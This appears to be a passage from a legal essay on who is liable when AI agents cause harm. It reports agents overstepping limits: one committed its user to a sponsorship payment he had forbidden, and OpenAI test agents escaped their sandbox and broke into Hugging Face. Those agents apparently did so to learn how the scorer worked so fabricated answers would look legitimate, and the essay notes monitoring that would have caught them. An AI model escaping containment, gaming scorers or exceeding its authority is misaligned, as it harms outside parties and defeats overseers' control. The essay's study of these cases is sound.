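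The comparison with independent contractors also risks rewarding operators for giving vague instructions. A homeowner does not usually pay for a builder's carelessness, partly because the homeowner does not control the builder's methods and partly because the builder can be made to pay. If giving an AI agent less guidance shifted liability in the same way, operators could protect themselves by telling it "you respond, dont ask me". Yao limits this risk by counting the autonomy a user knowingly granted against that user.

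Missing records would hurt the operator too. Yao thinks that if logs are incomplete, courts should be ready to draw conclusions against whoever controlled them. An operator who released a statement and a personality file, but not the full messages, could then struggle to prove that they never ordered the attack.

### A sponsorship agreed overnight

Another agent caused trouble in one night. The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes how Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a small San Francisco company, wanted to speak at the World Economic Forum in Davos. One evening in January he asked an agent to arrange it and went to bed. The agent found people connected with the event, sent them text messages and negotiated at length with a Swiss businessman. By morning it had agreed, against Heyneman's instructions, to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a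 corporate sponsorship.

Heyneman could not pay. The organisers threatened to bar him, and in the end he paid nearly €4,000 just to attend.

Yao classifies this as joint planning. Buying a sponsorship is a recognisable way to get a speaking slot, so the agent had not adopted a new goal. But a general request for access does not authorise a five-figure payment. The company that supplied the agent might be liable if it set no spending limit and required no confirmation. Heyneman would bear more of the fault if he had knowingly let the agent make contracts without restriction.

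The harmful act came within hours in both cases, so elapsed time gives no reason to judge the two operators differently. Heyneman looks less culpable than MJ Rathbun's operator for other reasons. He had given an instruction that the agent broke, he told the organisers that he could not pay, and most of the known cost fell on him. His mistake was to rely on an instruction that the agent could disregard. Andrew Lee, whose company made the software, recommends letting an agent draft any number of emails but preventing it from sending any without approval. He also told CBS News, in *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?*, that such problems can arise when a user's instructions conflict. If Heyneman's instructions conflicted, he shares the blame for the misunderstanding, but the approval step would have protected him from that as well.

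### Whether an AI agent can go on a frolic

One objection to Yao's use of the frolic rule is that a frolic requires the worker to have a purpose of their own. The cart driver wanted to see his friend. In a case that reached the Maine Supreme Judicial Court, the trial judge cleared an employer because the employee's conduct was "not actuated by a purpose to serve" it. An AI agent has no friends or wages, and if it also has no purposes of its own, whatever it does is either the operator's business or a malfunction, and the operator can never use frolic as a defense.

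Yao would examine the log instead of looking for motives. If the invoice agent stopped chasing debts and began posting abusive restaurant reviews, no chain of steps would connect the reviews to the firm's money, and a court could see that without deciding what the agent wanted. Some existing law takes a similar approach. Under the test in the Arizona case *Engler v. Gulf Interstate*, an employee acts outside the job when following an independent course that does not further the employer's purposes and that the employer has no right to control. Both conditions concern the employer, and the second would usually defeat an operator's plea, because an operator normally keeps the right to control the agent even when it does something useless.

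The answer shows that courts could apply the rule to software, but it doesn't show that operators should benefit from it. When a driver goes on a frolic, the injured pedestrian can still sue the driver. Nobody can sue an agent that has drifted, so Yao would hold its developer strictly liable. That could work against a company that sells a companion chatbot. But Shambaugh would have to pursue the makers of free software, or the makers of a model that nobody has identified.

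The plea is even weaker when the agent can edit its own instructions. Suppose MJ Rathbun had rewritten its personality file until it was campaigning against gatekeepers as well as fixing bugs. On Yao's test, that could count as a new goal, and so as a frolic. But the operator had left a line in the file inviting the agent to change it, and so could not easily argue that the new goal was unauthorized.

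## The Hugging Face intrusion: an unforeseen strategy after earlier warnings

MJ Rathbun's operator could argue that nobody had seen an agent attack someone's reputation outside a laboratory before. OpenAI could make a weaker version of that argument about an incident in July 2026. It was testing how well several of its models could hack. Agents running on those models got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform AI developers use to share models and data. Nobody at OpenAI had ordered the intrusion or predicted the route the agents took. But its staff had seen agents exceed their limits weeks earlier, and the company had restarted the tests four days before the intrusion.

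OpenAI was both the developer and the operator. Most of the activity came from a research model that it never meant to release. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in public products to measure the models' full hacking ability.

### What OpenAI knew, and when

The main dates come from OpenAI's public account of 26 August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and the technical report released with it.

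| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and saw agents reach the internet when they should not have | No wider security response followed |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to agents taking a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
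| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity knocked out an internal service | It opened a security incident, took the service offline and withdrew the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | OpenAI had blocked the weaknesses it knew about | It resumed the tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems | It did not notice |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion | It asked, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected its own data |
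| 19–20 July | Another alert led OpenAI to the agents' activity | It connected the activity with Hugging Face and told the company |
| 21 July | | It announced publicly that its models were responsible |

OpenAI made the connection partly by luck. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 20 July to cancel some credentials that OpenAI's investigation had found. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same intrusion.

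The intrusion began about six weeks after the first warning and two weeks after the alert of 27 June. Those intervals do not reduce OpenAI's responsibility, because they gave it time to act. The restart on 7 July is especially important because OpenAI made a new decision to run the agents, with much more evidence about them than it had in May.

The earlier decisions are harder to connect with the harm. If OpenAI had stopped the run on 27 June, it might have repaired the damage and started again, as it did in July, and the agents might have found the same new way out. A critic has to argue that a halt would have led someone to ask why supposedly isolated agents were communicating.

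The late-May warning may have been a better opportunity, because OpenAI was still training its research models in May and June. Its later review found that attempts to get round limits became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training then reinforced this behaviour. A quick response in May might have changed what the model learned. But OpenAI discovered the trend only after the intrusion, so the trend is better evidence of what staff could have found by looking than of what they knew.

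### The tasks that no model had solved

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must find and use a weakness in software to retrieve a hidden answer. Of these tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some may have no solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the incident.

The unsolved tasks were only 22% of the test, so agents discussed them far more than their number would suggest. Per task, an unsolved one came up about 47 times as often as one of the other 700:

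(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible, and that some pursued riskier strategies as they spent more effort on reasoning. The same persistence makes an invoice agent look for another address when an email bounces. An agent with no acceptable way to finish or stop will probably make more attempts the longer it runs, and it tends to run out of acceptable options first.

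OpenAI could have listed the 198 tasks before July from its own test results. It could not have known the 93% figure, and that figure measures what agents discussed, not which of them broke into anything. A task that no model has solved is not necessarily flawed, since a test of the most capable models needs some tasks that earlier models failed. The figures therefore support the modest prediction that agents stuck on these tasks were the most likely to go beyond their instructions, so OpenAI had reason to watch those agents most closely or give them a safe way to stop.

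Even someone who had made that prediction might have been wrong about the agents' motive. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), they found that the agents could already produce the answers without solving the tasks properly. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could make those answers look legitimate. OpenAI's scorer did not check whether answers looked legitimate, so the effort could not have improved their results.

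Voss (2026), in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, also points to a published warning, the May paper that introduced ExploitGym, which had authors from several universities and companies, including OpenAI. In its experiments, an earlier model, GPT-5.5, retrieved 210 answers, but 90 did not count because the model had used a weakness other than the assigned one. This showed that these agents prioritized getting the answer over getting it in the intended way. Voss, a software developer, thinks the paper predicted what happened in July, which goes too far, because an agent that passes a task by the wrong method has not attacked another company.

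### A harder route to predict and an easier breach

A breach of some kind can be likely even when its exact route is nearly impossible to predict. Suppose each step carries an independent 0.1% chance of a serious breach, the same illustrative figure used for the invoice agent's messages. The chance of at least one breach is then about 1% over ten steps and about 63% over a thousand.

Suppose an observer guesses the agent's next move correctly 90% of the time, which would be impressive. The chance of guessing all *n* moves correctly is then 0.9ⁿ.

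| Steps | Chance of predicting the whole route | Chance of at least one serious breach |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 1% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 10% |
| 1,000 | Practically zero | 63% |

On these assumptions, a run of a thousand steps makes a breach more likely than not, although almost certainly nobody could have predicted the route. An operator who cites the length of the run to show that the route was unforeseeable therefore also strengthens the evidence that it should have expected a breach.

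The 63% figure depends heavily on the assumption that the steps are independent. Suppose instead that one run in a hundred is dangerous, with a 10% chance of a breach at each step, and that the other ninety-nine carry no risk. The average risk per step is still 0.1%, but a dangerous run will almost certainly cause a breach over a thousand steps, so the overall chance is about 1% rather than 63%. An operator who knows only the average risk per step cannot tell which figure is closer to the truth.

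The incident looks more like the second case, because the trouble was concentrated on a minority of tasks. That helps an operator who could not tell the dangerous runs from the safe ones, but it helps OpenAI less, because OpenAI could have identified the unsolved tasks in advance.

An agent that found a way past a barrier could also tell the others, so one success could lead to hundreds. It therefore makes little sense to treat each agent as an independent trial. The risk also changed over time. OpenAI's repairs in early July presumably lowered it for a while, and the agents' search for new weaknesses raised it again.

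The roughly 17,000 actions that Hugging Face recorded do not belong in the formula. They were part of the intrusion, so they cannot show how likely an intrusion was beforehand.

### The case for OpenAI

OpenAI had a good reason to run the test, because a company cannot decide which safeguards the public version of its model needs without knowing how well the model can hack. Voss notes that making a model refuse less during such a test is standard practice in the industry, and mentions that several people have compared it to taking the brakes off a car for a crash test, which they say does not make the crash a crime.

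OpenAI had also tried to contain the agents. It ran them in an environment that it had tested and meant to be isolated, but they got out through previously unknown flaws. When the agents caused an outage in early July, OpenAI withdrew their credentials, blocked the weaknesses it had found and reported one of them to the company that made the software. A reasonable manager might have thought on 7 July that the danger had passed.

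The people in charge also lacked important information. OpenAI says that the message board and the significance of the agents' communication were not apparent to the leaders handling the July incident. The earlier warnings are easier to connect to Hugging Face in hindsight. On 27 June, an on-call responder saw agents in a hacking test doing something that looked like hacking, and did not know which company they would reach two weeks later.

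Security experts told Fortune (2026) that nobody can predict every move of such systems or every weakness they might use. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. These disclosures make OpenAI look less unusual, although a whole industry can be careless in the same way.

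### The case against OpenAI

Nobody at OpenAI foresaw the route, but the route was only the manner of the harm. OpenAI had already been warned that agents were getting past the limits on their communication and internet access. Those earlier breaches affected OpenAI's own systems, and breaking into another company is more serious. But the main reason to keep hacking agents off the internet is that they might hack something there, so evidence that the barrier did not hold was also evidence of that danger.

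The leaders' lack of information excuses them as individuals more than it excuses the company. By 27 June, responders had traced the suspicious activity to agents using the message board. The leaders who took over eight days later did not understand its significance, even though colleagues had seen it twice. OpenAI had designed the system for passing such findings upwards, and it has since introduced clearer rules about when staff must report a problem and who can stop a run. A company has good reason to set such rules before it runs hundreds of hacking agents.

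The lack of monitoring is harder to excuse. OpenAI had software that checks its models' written reasoning for misconduct. It used this on many training runs and on most internal use of coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI improved the software after the incident, when it knew what to look for. Still, the agents did little to disguise their reasoning, and one described the attack in its notes as "arguably unauthorized".

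The crash-test comparison is weak when it comes to monitoring, because people who take the brakes off a test car still clear the track. OpenAI could not have measured the models' full ability with its normal safeguards on. It later found that its normal instructions and controls for ChatGPT can make agents over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems. But software that only reads what an agent writes and alerts a person does not stop the agent from showing what it can do. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune that constantly watching the logs "sounds like 101 of agent monitoring".

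The experts' warning that nobody can predict every move supports Delangue's criticism more than it supports OpenAI. An operator who cannot tell which barrier an agent will attack needs a precaution that works whichever barrier that is even more. Pausing was also a realistic option, since OpenAI had paused a different model after it left its test environment and posted to GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

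OpenAI's two documents differ slightly on how far the company was at fault. In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In the public account published the same day, it wrote "should have". "Could have" is compatible with a reasonable mistake, while "should have" comes close to admitting a careless one.

On this evidence, OpenAI was careless mainly in resuming the tests on 7 July without closer monitoring. Nothing in the public record suggests that anyone wanted the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI resembles an invoice firm that limits its agent's access but responds too weakly to alerts that the agent is bypassing those limits.

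The number of agent decisions between deployment and the attack does not reduce OpenAI's responsibility. METR and Redwood counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Others refused, some calling it unethical. If each agent's choice reduced the operator's responsibility, OpenAI would be much less responsible for an attack by 700 agents than for an attack by one. But OpenAI had started all 700 and was not monitoring the reasoning of any of them.

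### A hacking law written for people who mean to break in

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law that Morris broke, fits this incident badly because it requires an intentional break-in. Nobody at OpenAI meant to break into Hugging Face, or knew that the agents had done so until a week later.

A newer part of the law covers a person who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue in *AI Gone Rogue*, a note from a US law firm, that it might apply to a company that runs a highly capable hacking model with its safeguards off and some connection to the outside world. OpenAI's warnings are good evidence that it disregarded a risk, but they do not show that anyone there intended the access, which the law also requires.

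Cohen and colleagues mention a case against the carmaker Porsche, in which a court allowed a claim over a remote software update that had unintentionally damaged a car's system. The case helps establish damage, but Porsche had chosen to send the update to the car, whereas OpenAI had not chosen to send anything to Hugging Face. Victims can also sue for compensation under the law, but only over a violation, so a civil claim faces the same problem.

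A prosecutor could argue that the agents themselves intended the break-in and that their intention counts as OpenAI's. Voss objects that this treats the model as a legal person. That may not follow, since a legislature could attribute a system's conduct to its operator without giving the system any rights, much as owners answer for their animals. But a court would need a legal basis to do this in a criminal case, and *Morris* does not provide one. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that, according to several law firms, no court has decided how to determine intent when an AI program rather than a person causes an intrusion.

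President Trump signed an executive order in June directing the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to access computers illegally. The order does not change what prosecutors have to prove.

Because of this gap, an operator could reduce its exposure to criminal charges by removing the person who supervises an agent. Voss illustrates this problem with the death of Elaine Herzberg, who was struck by an Uber test car that was driving itself. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment, but prosecutors did not charge Uber, although the company had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking. The person at the wheel was the easiest to prosecute, and when nobody is supervising an agent, there may be no one in that position.

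### Gabriel Weil's answer

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, compares the agents with employees. eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* quotes an article in which he wrote that if a human employee of OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI "would be liable for the employee's wrongful conduct". The agents were on a detour rather than a frolic, because they were pursuing the goal OpenAI had set, though by means it had forbidden. But according to Voss, Weil thinks employer liability doesn't apply because the agents are not employees.

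Weil proposes strict liability for developing the most advanced AI, as already applies to activities such as blasting with explosives and keeping wild animals. He would also require developers to have insurance from their first internal use of a model. A rule that began at a product's launch would not have covered the main model in this incident, which was never released to the public. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, he would also increase the required insurance as models become more dangerous, and use punitive damages to cover risks that nobody can insure.

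Strict liability would determine who pays for the repairs. But it would apply equally to a company that had no warning and one that had several, so judging blame would still require the record from May to July.

Courts might reach a similar result here under existing negligence law. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that courts do not always need to understand an AI system's internal workings (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026). If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone. Similarly, a court might infer from the presence of OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face's servers that containment had failed, without tracing every step the agents took. It would still have to decide whether OpenAI had been careless in containing them.

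### Investigations and lawsuits

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew whose agents were responsible. According to Voss, Delangue later said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. eNCA reports that he also said his company would not take legal action. The most obvious claimant is not suing, so other parties have brought the cases.

State officials acted first. On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General's Office announced that 15 states were demanding an explanation from OpenAI (*Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Later that month, Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI for information. The Alabama Attorney General's Office criticised the company for a "complete lack of oversight" (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). That criticism is hard to reconcile with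 the repairs the company made in early July.

On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, sued OpenAI in a California court. LASST claims that people at OpenAI caused the access to Hugging Face "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It is suing under California's computer-access and unfair-competition laws and wants a court order to prevent further intrusions, rather than compensation for Hugging Face. OpenAI calls the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

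The earlier warnings help LASST by showing that some staff knew agents were breaking limits, but they may not be enough, because they do not show that anyone knew about Hugging Face before 20 July. Wilful blindness usually means suspecting something and deliberately avoiding confirmation. The advice not to stop the run on 27 June could fit that description if the responders suspected something worse and chose not to look. If they only misjudged what they had found, it was an ordinary mistake.

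California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a separate suit on 16 November. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public about its safety and of creating a "public nuisance" (broadly, endangering the community). He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices he considers dangerous. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. There are no public reports of a settlement in either case.

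*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable". That is too strong if he meant the route or the victim, but reasonable if he meant that hacking agents with a record of escaping their limits might attack someone outside the company. His deception claim depends less on what was foreseeable, because if OpenAI told the public that its safeguards were reliable when its own staff had evidence that they were not, the statement could be misleading even if nobody could have predicted the attack.

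Lopez (2026) argues in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* that California could sue because the agents clearly belonged to OpenAI. For several days in July, though, Hugging Face did not know whose they were. OpenAI then identified itself and published its decisions, and it had the money to pay a judgment. An operator that ran agents through rented servers under a false name might have caused the same damage and never appeared in court. Two US senators have since proposed a bill to make companies liable when their agents hack others, but a victim would still have to find out which company to sue.

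## California's ban on the defence that the AI acted autonomously

In October 2025, months before the Hugging Face intrusion, California's governor signed Assembly Bill 316, which prevents defendants in civil cases, including operators of AI agents, from arguing that an AI caused the harm by itself. The law firm Baker Botts says the ban took effect on 1 January 2026 and calls it "narrow but targeted".

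The ban is a single sentence in *Civil Code section 1714.46*. In lawsuits against anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff, the defendant cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The word "used" covers operators, so the invoice firm could not avoid the ban by pointing out that another company built its agent.

In their bill analysis *AB 316* (2025), staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection expected the definition of AI to cover everything from search engines to the most advanced models. The ban applies equally whether the AI made one decision or four hundred, and whether it ran for ten minutes or a month.

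Defendants can still raise any other affirmative defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability". An affirmative defence can defeat a claim even if the plaintiff proves every part of it. Defendants can also offer evidence that another person or entity was partly at fault.

### "The AI did it" and "nobody could have foreseen this"

Suppose an invoice firm's AI agent falsely accuses a debtor, who is then suspended and sues the firm. In California, the firm's lawyer cannot argue that the agent weighed its options and chose to accuse her, so the accusation was the agent's act and not the firm's. This holds however many decisions the agent made. But the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) explains that plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claims. In a negligence case, the debtor has to show that the firm was careless and that its carelessness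 led to her suspension.

The second firm's lawyer argues that no reasonable firm would have expected an agent to find a confidential fraud hotline and file a false report there. The lawyer can still make this argument, though it may fail if the judge treats the hotline as only the way a foreseeable harm came about. The argument is also getting weaker, because Anthropic has disclosed that its models sent a fake tip to the police during testing, as Stanciuc (2026) mentions in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. A firm that deploys an agent after that news can hardly say that nobody had imagined an agent making a false report to the authorities.

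A third lawyer might combine the two arguments and call the agent's independent choice an unforeseeable intervening cause. In a September 2025 analysis collected in CalMatters' *AB 316*, Assembly staff wrote that defendants might argue that an AI had acted unforeseeably, "a contention this bill seeks to foreclose". But the version of the bill they were describing expressly lets defendants offer evidence about foreseeability. A judge would probably follow the text of the law over the staff's account of its purpose.

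Comparing the agent to an ordinary machine is one way to separate the permitted part of the argument from the banned part. If a boiler bursts in a way no engineer could have expected, its owner can say so without claiming that the boiler made a choice. The third lawyer should likewise be free to show that the accusation was surprising, but not to argue that the firm is less responsible because the agent chose it. On this reading, California has rejected the decision claim in civil cases and left the novelty claim to the courts.

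The reference to the fault of "any other person or entity" could allow the banned defence in another form. If an AI agent counted as an entity, a firm could ask the jury to assign most of the fault to its own agent. Courts will more likely read "entity" as meaning something that can be sued, such as a company.

The privacy committee's staff also wondered whether owners of a rogue AI would argue that it had acted outside its duties, as employers sometimes argue about workers. The ban should stop a firm from using this argument to excuse its own carelessness. The ban may not help a plaintiff who relies on vicarious liability, because she would have to persuade a court to treat the agent like an employee and then show that making the accusation was part of its job.

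### Whether the ban changed the law

The industry group TechNet objected that the bill would remove arguments about foreseeability and careful design, and so risk imposing strict liability for any harm involving AI. The privacy committee's staff replied that the bill did not change the basis for liability and only removed a "theoretical defense" that nobody appeared to have used in California and that probably would not have worked.

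TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce then raised a narrower concern, that judges might exclude any evidence about an AI system, even if it was relevant to "causation, foreseeability of harm, and the comparative fault of other parties". On 2 September 2025, senators added a clause protecting these three kinds of evidence. The Senate passed the bill 38–0 six days later, and the Assembly accepted the changes 78–0. In the Children's Advocacy Institute's *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter urging the governor to sign, one of the bill's sponsors said the amendments had removed the opposition.

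The best example of this defence that legislative staff could find came from Canada. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards. The airline then refused the discount because he had not applied before the flight. It argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay $812.02 in damages and fees. The case shows that a large company has tried the argument, but it involved a chatbot's wrong answer about a refund, not a long series of decisions by an agent.

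Staff also gave an invented example that suggests the ban often makes little difference. A company skips recommended safety tests on navigation software for self-driving cars. A car using the software reaches an unmarked road closure, speeds up instead of stopping, and hits a pedestrian. Staff wrote that under the bill, the pedestrian would win by showing flaws in the design or testing, whatever the AI "decided". But she should win without the bill too, because the risk of this kind of collision is what makes it careless to skip the tests.

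The ban matters more if a court is inclined to treat an agent like the drug user in *Kennedy*, whose free choice broke the causal chain. Without the ban, a careless operator could argue that its agent's choice also broke the chain, even if the harm was foreseeable. That argument is weak for the same reasons as any claim that an AI agent is a free adult, but it had some chance of success. Staff noted that existing law recognises independent causes as a defence and that no statute had addressed AI autonomy. California's ban now rules out the argument in civil cases. *Kennedy* was a criminal case, and the ban does not cover prosecutions.

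Resolving the question early has some value even if defendants would usually have lost. The Children's Advocacy Institute expects fewer motions and appeals, and more early settlements. It points out that courts took 25 years to decide that Amazon's marketplace was subject to the same product liability laws as a corner shop. The Senate Appropriations Committee warned that removing a defence might encourage more people to sue. If so, courts would spend about $10,500 more for each eight-hour day. Both predictions could be right, because there could be more lawsuits with less argument in each.

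The ban may do little in the California lawsuits against OpenAI, because Hugging Face is not one of the plaintiffs. OpenAI could therefore question whether its agents harmed "the plaintiff". It could also deny that anyone at the company knew about the intrusion at the time, and the ban does not affect claims about what people knew.

### England's answer without a statute

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), the expert panel on English law, reached a similar result without recommending new legislation. The Society for Computers and Law's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) describes how victims can bring existing claims such as negligence, product liability and defamation. The debtor in the invoice case could bring at least two of these claims.

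Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* (2026) reports the panel's view that a business cannot avoid responsibility just because a chatbot produced the false information, and that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable later harms. The debtor's most likely target is therefore the invoice firm, especially if it adapted a general model to chase debts. The panel also thinks a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without people, but this would help the firm mainly if it had bought a finished debt-collection agent.

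CMS's *UKJT consultation* covers the panel's draft definition of AI as "a technology that is autonomous". The term was meant to capture an unpredictable relationship between input and output, opaque reasoning, and limited user control over the output. Under that definition, an operator who says "our agent was unpredictable" has only said that it was using AI. To excuse itself, the operator would have to explain why this kind of harm was unforeseeable even though it knowingly chose an unpredictable tool.

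The panel also says that professionals can be liable for negligently failing to use AI when a competent colleague would have used it. This means that deploying AI is not always careless in itself, so a critic has to identify something wrong with how the operator deployed or supervised the agent.

Mishcon de Reya notes in its commentary on the final statement that the panel expanded its analysis of *non-delegable duties*. A person who owes such a duty remains liable if someone else performs it badly, even if they chose that person carefully. English courts recognise these duties mainly towards people in the defendant's care, such as hospital patients and schoolchildren. A hospital that let an agent decide who gets surgery first might therefore be liable for the agent's mistakes even if it had tested the agent well. The invoice firm probably owes no such duty to its debtors.

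### Two proposals in Congress

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Stanciuc quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent telling Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build". But Gabriel Weil, the law professor who favours strict liability for advanced AI, warned in the same report that an agent might do something a person could be prosecuted for, and that current law might hold nobody liable. If Weil is right, the administration is relying on liability that does not yet exist for some of the most serious harms.

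Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to close this gap for hacking with their AI Agent Accountability Act. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that the Act would make both operators and developers criminally and civilly liable. According to 葉 (2026), in the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, an operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking, while a developer would be liable if it failed to install reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking.

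If the bill follows that description, it is stricter on developers than on operators. Almost every developer of an advanced coding agent should know that it can hack, so the dispute would be about whether the safeguards were reasonable. An operator could avoid liability by showing that it did not know what its agent would do, which is easier to show if it never reads the logs. Courts could limit this by treating wilful blindness as knowledge, but ordinary neglect would still be a defence. In an incident like the Hugging Face intrusion, the developer's test would matter more, because OpenAI both built and ran the agents and was testing their ability to hack.

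Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has gone further. On 7 October she released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act (press release, Targeted News Service). Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.

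| Rule | Who bears the loss | Is the AI's autonomy an excuse? | Is unforeseeability an excuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 316 | The operator or the developer, depending on what the plaintiff can prove | No | It can be |
| UKJT statement (not binding) | Either, but rarely the maker of a general-purpose model if the harm was unforeseeable | Not by itself, and it may point towards the developer | It can be |
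| Hawley–Murphy bill (hacking only) | Operators who knew, and developers who should have known and lacked reasonable safeguards | No | Partly, because both tests depend on knowledge |
| Trahan's draft | The developer | No | Much less, because taking care is no defence |

Two older federal proposals differ in how they would treat operators. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), a draft from March would require both developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm. The invoice firm would clearly owe that duty. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's one-page guide, the AI LEAD Act would make a deployer liable if it substantially modified or intentionally misused an AI system. A firm that only gave an ordinary agent too much freedom might have done neither.

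### The case for strict liability

One argument for strict liability is that negligence law lets a careful operator ignore the harm that remains after it has taken precautions. Suppose an unreviewed agent would do an average of £6,000 of harm a year to outsiders, and paying someone £1,000 a year to check its messages would reduce that to £2,000. A sensible firm pays for the checks under either rule, because they prevent £4,000 of harm that it would otherwise have to pay for. The remaining £2,000 of harm is treated differently, since a firm that makes the checks was not careless and so pays nothing for it under negligence, but must pay for it under strict liability.

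| Staff costs the agent saves the firm | Firm's gain under negligence | Firm's gain under strict liability | Overall gain, counting harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | £9,000 | £7,000 | £7,000 |
| £2,500 | £1,500 | −£500 | −£500 |

In the second row, the firm would run the agent under negligence law even though the agent does more harm than good overall. Strict liability would lead the firm to switch it off. This argument does not depend on predicting how the agent will cause harm, because an operator can know from experience roughly how much harm its agents do to outsiders each year without foreseeing any particular accusation.

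The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, has drafted a model law that would make developers of the most powerful systems strictly liable for catastrophic harm. It argues that victims cannot prove carelessness when a few laboratories hold the evidence about design, training and safety. The debtor has a smaller version of this problem, because the firm holds the agent's log. But courts could solve much of it while keeping liability based on fault, by making the firm disclose the log or by presuming carelessness if it kept none.

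### The case against it

Strict liability can also stop people from using agents that do more good than harm. Suppose a clinic's agent has the same costs as in the second row of the table, but also finds earlier appointments for patients. This is worth £1,500 a year to them in total, but the clinic cannot charge them for it. Counting the patients' benefit, the agent is worth £1,000 a year overall. Under strict liability it still costs the clinic £500, so the clinic would switch it off. The objection is strongest for uses like this, where most of the benefit goes to people other than the operator, and weakest for debt collection, where the operator keeps nearly all of it.

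The industry group Chamber of Progress warned that even AB 316 would "chill investment and innovation" by causing a flood of lawsuits. The privacy committee's staff could not see why it would. The warning is more plausible for strict liability, which creates a new duty to pay, than for AB 316, which removes one defence and leaves the rest of the law in place. The effect of strict liability on investment also depends on whether insurers can price the risk, which is difficult while agents are changing quickly.

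Critics can also object that it is unfair to make someone pay who did nothing wrong. Supporters can reply that the payment is a cost of doing business, like rent. That reply works better for a company that runs thousands of agents than for a volunteer who runs one, because the company can spread its losses, while a single accident might ruin the volunteer.

### Developer or operator

People who accept strict liability still disagree about who should pay. In its summary of a separate model law on product liability, the Future of Life Institute argues that developers use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller businesses that can hardly test or repair the model. That complaint is fair when applied to a model's tendency to invent facts, but not to the settings that the invoice firm controlled, because the firm could require approval for messages to employers without access to the model.

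If developers alone had to pay for every false accusation, careless operators would have little reason to add that approval step. A developer could raise its prices, but careful customers would then pay for the careless ones unless the developer could tell them apart. It could also build in an approval step that customers cannot switch off, but not in freely modifiable software like OpenClaw, which ran the agent that attacked Shambaugh. Holding operators strictly liable has the opposite weakness, because an operator cannot retrain a dishonest model. A victim who can sue both is better protected, and the developer and operator can then dispute how to divide the damages.

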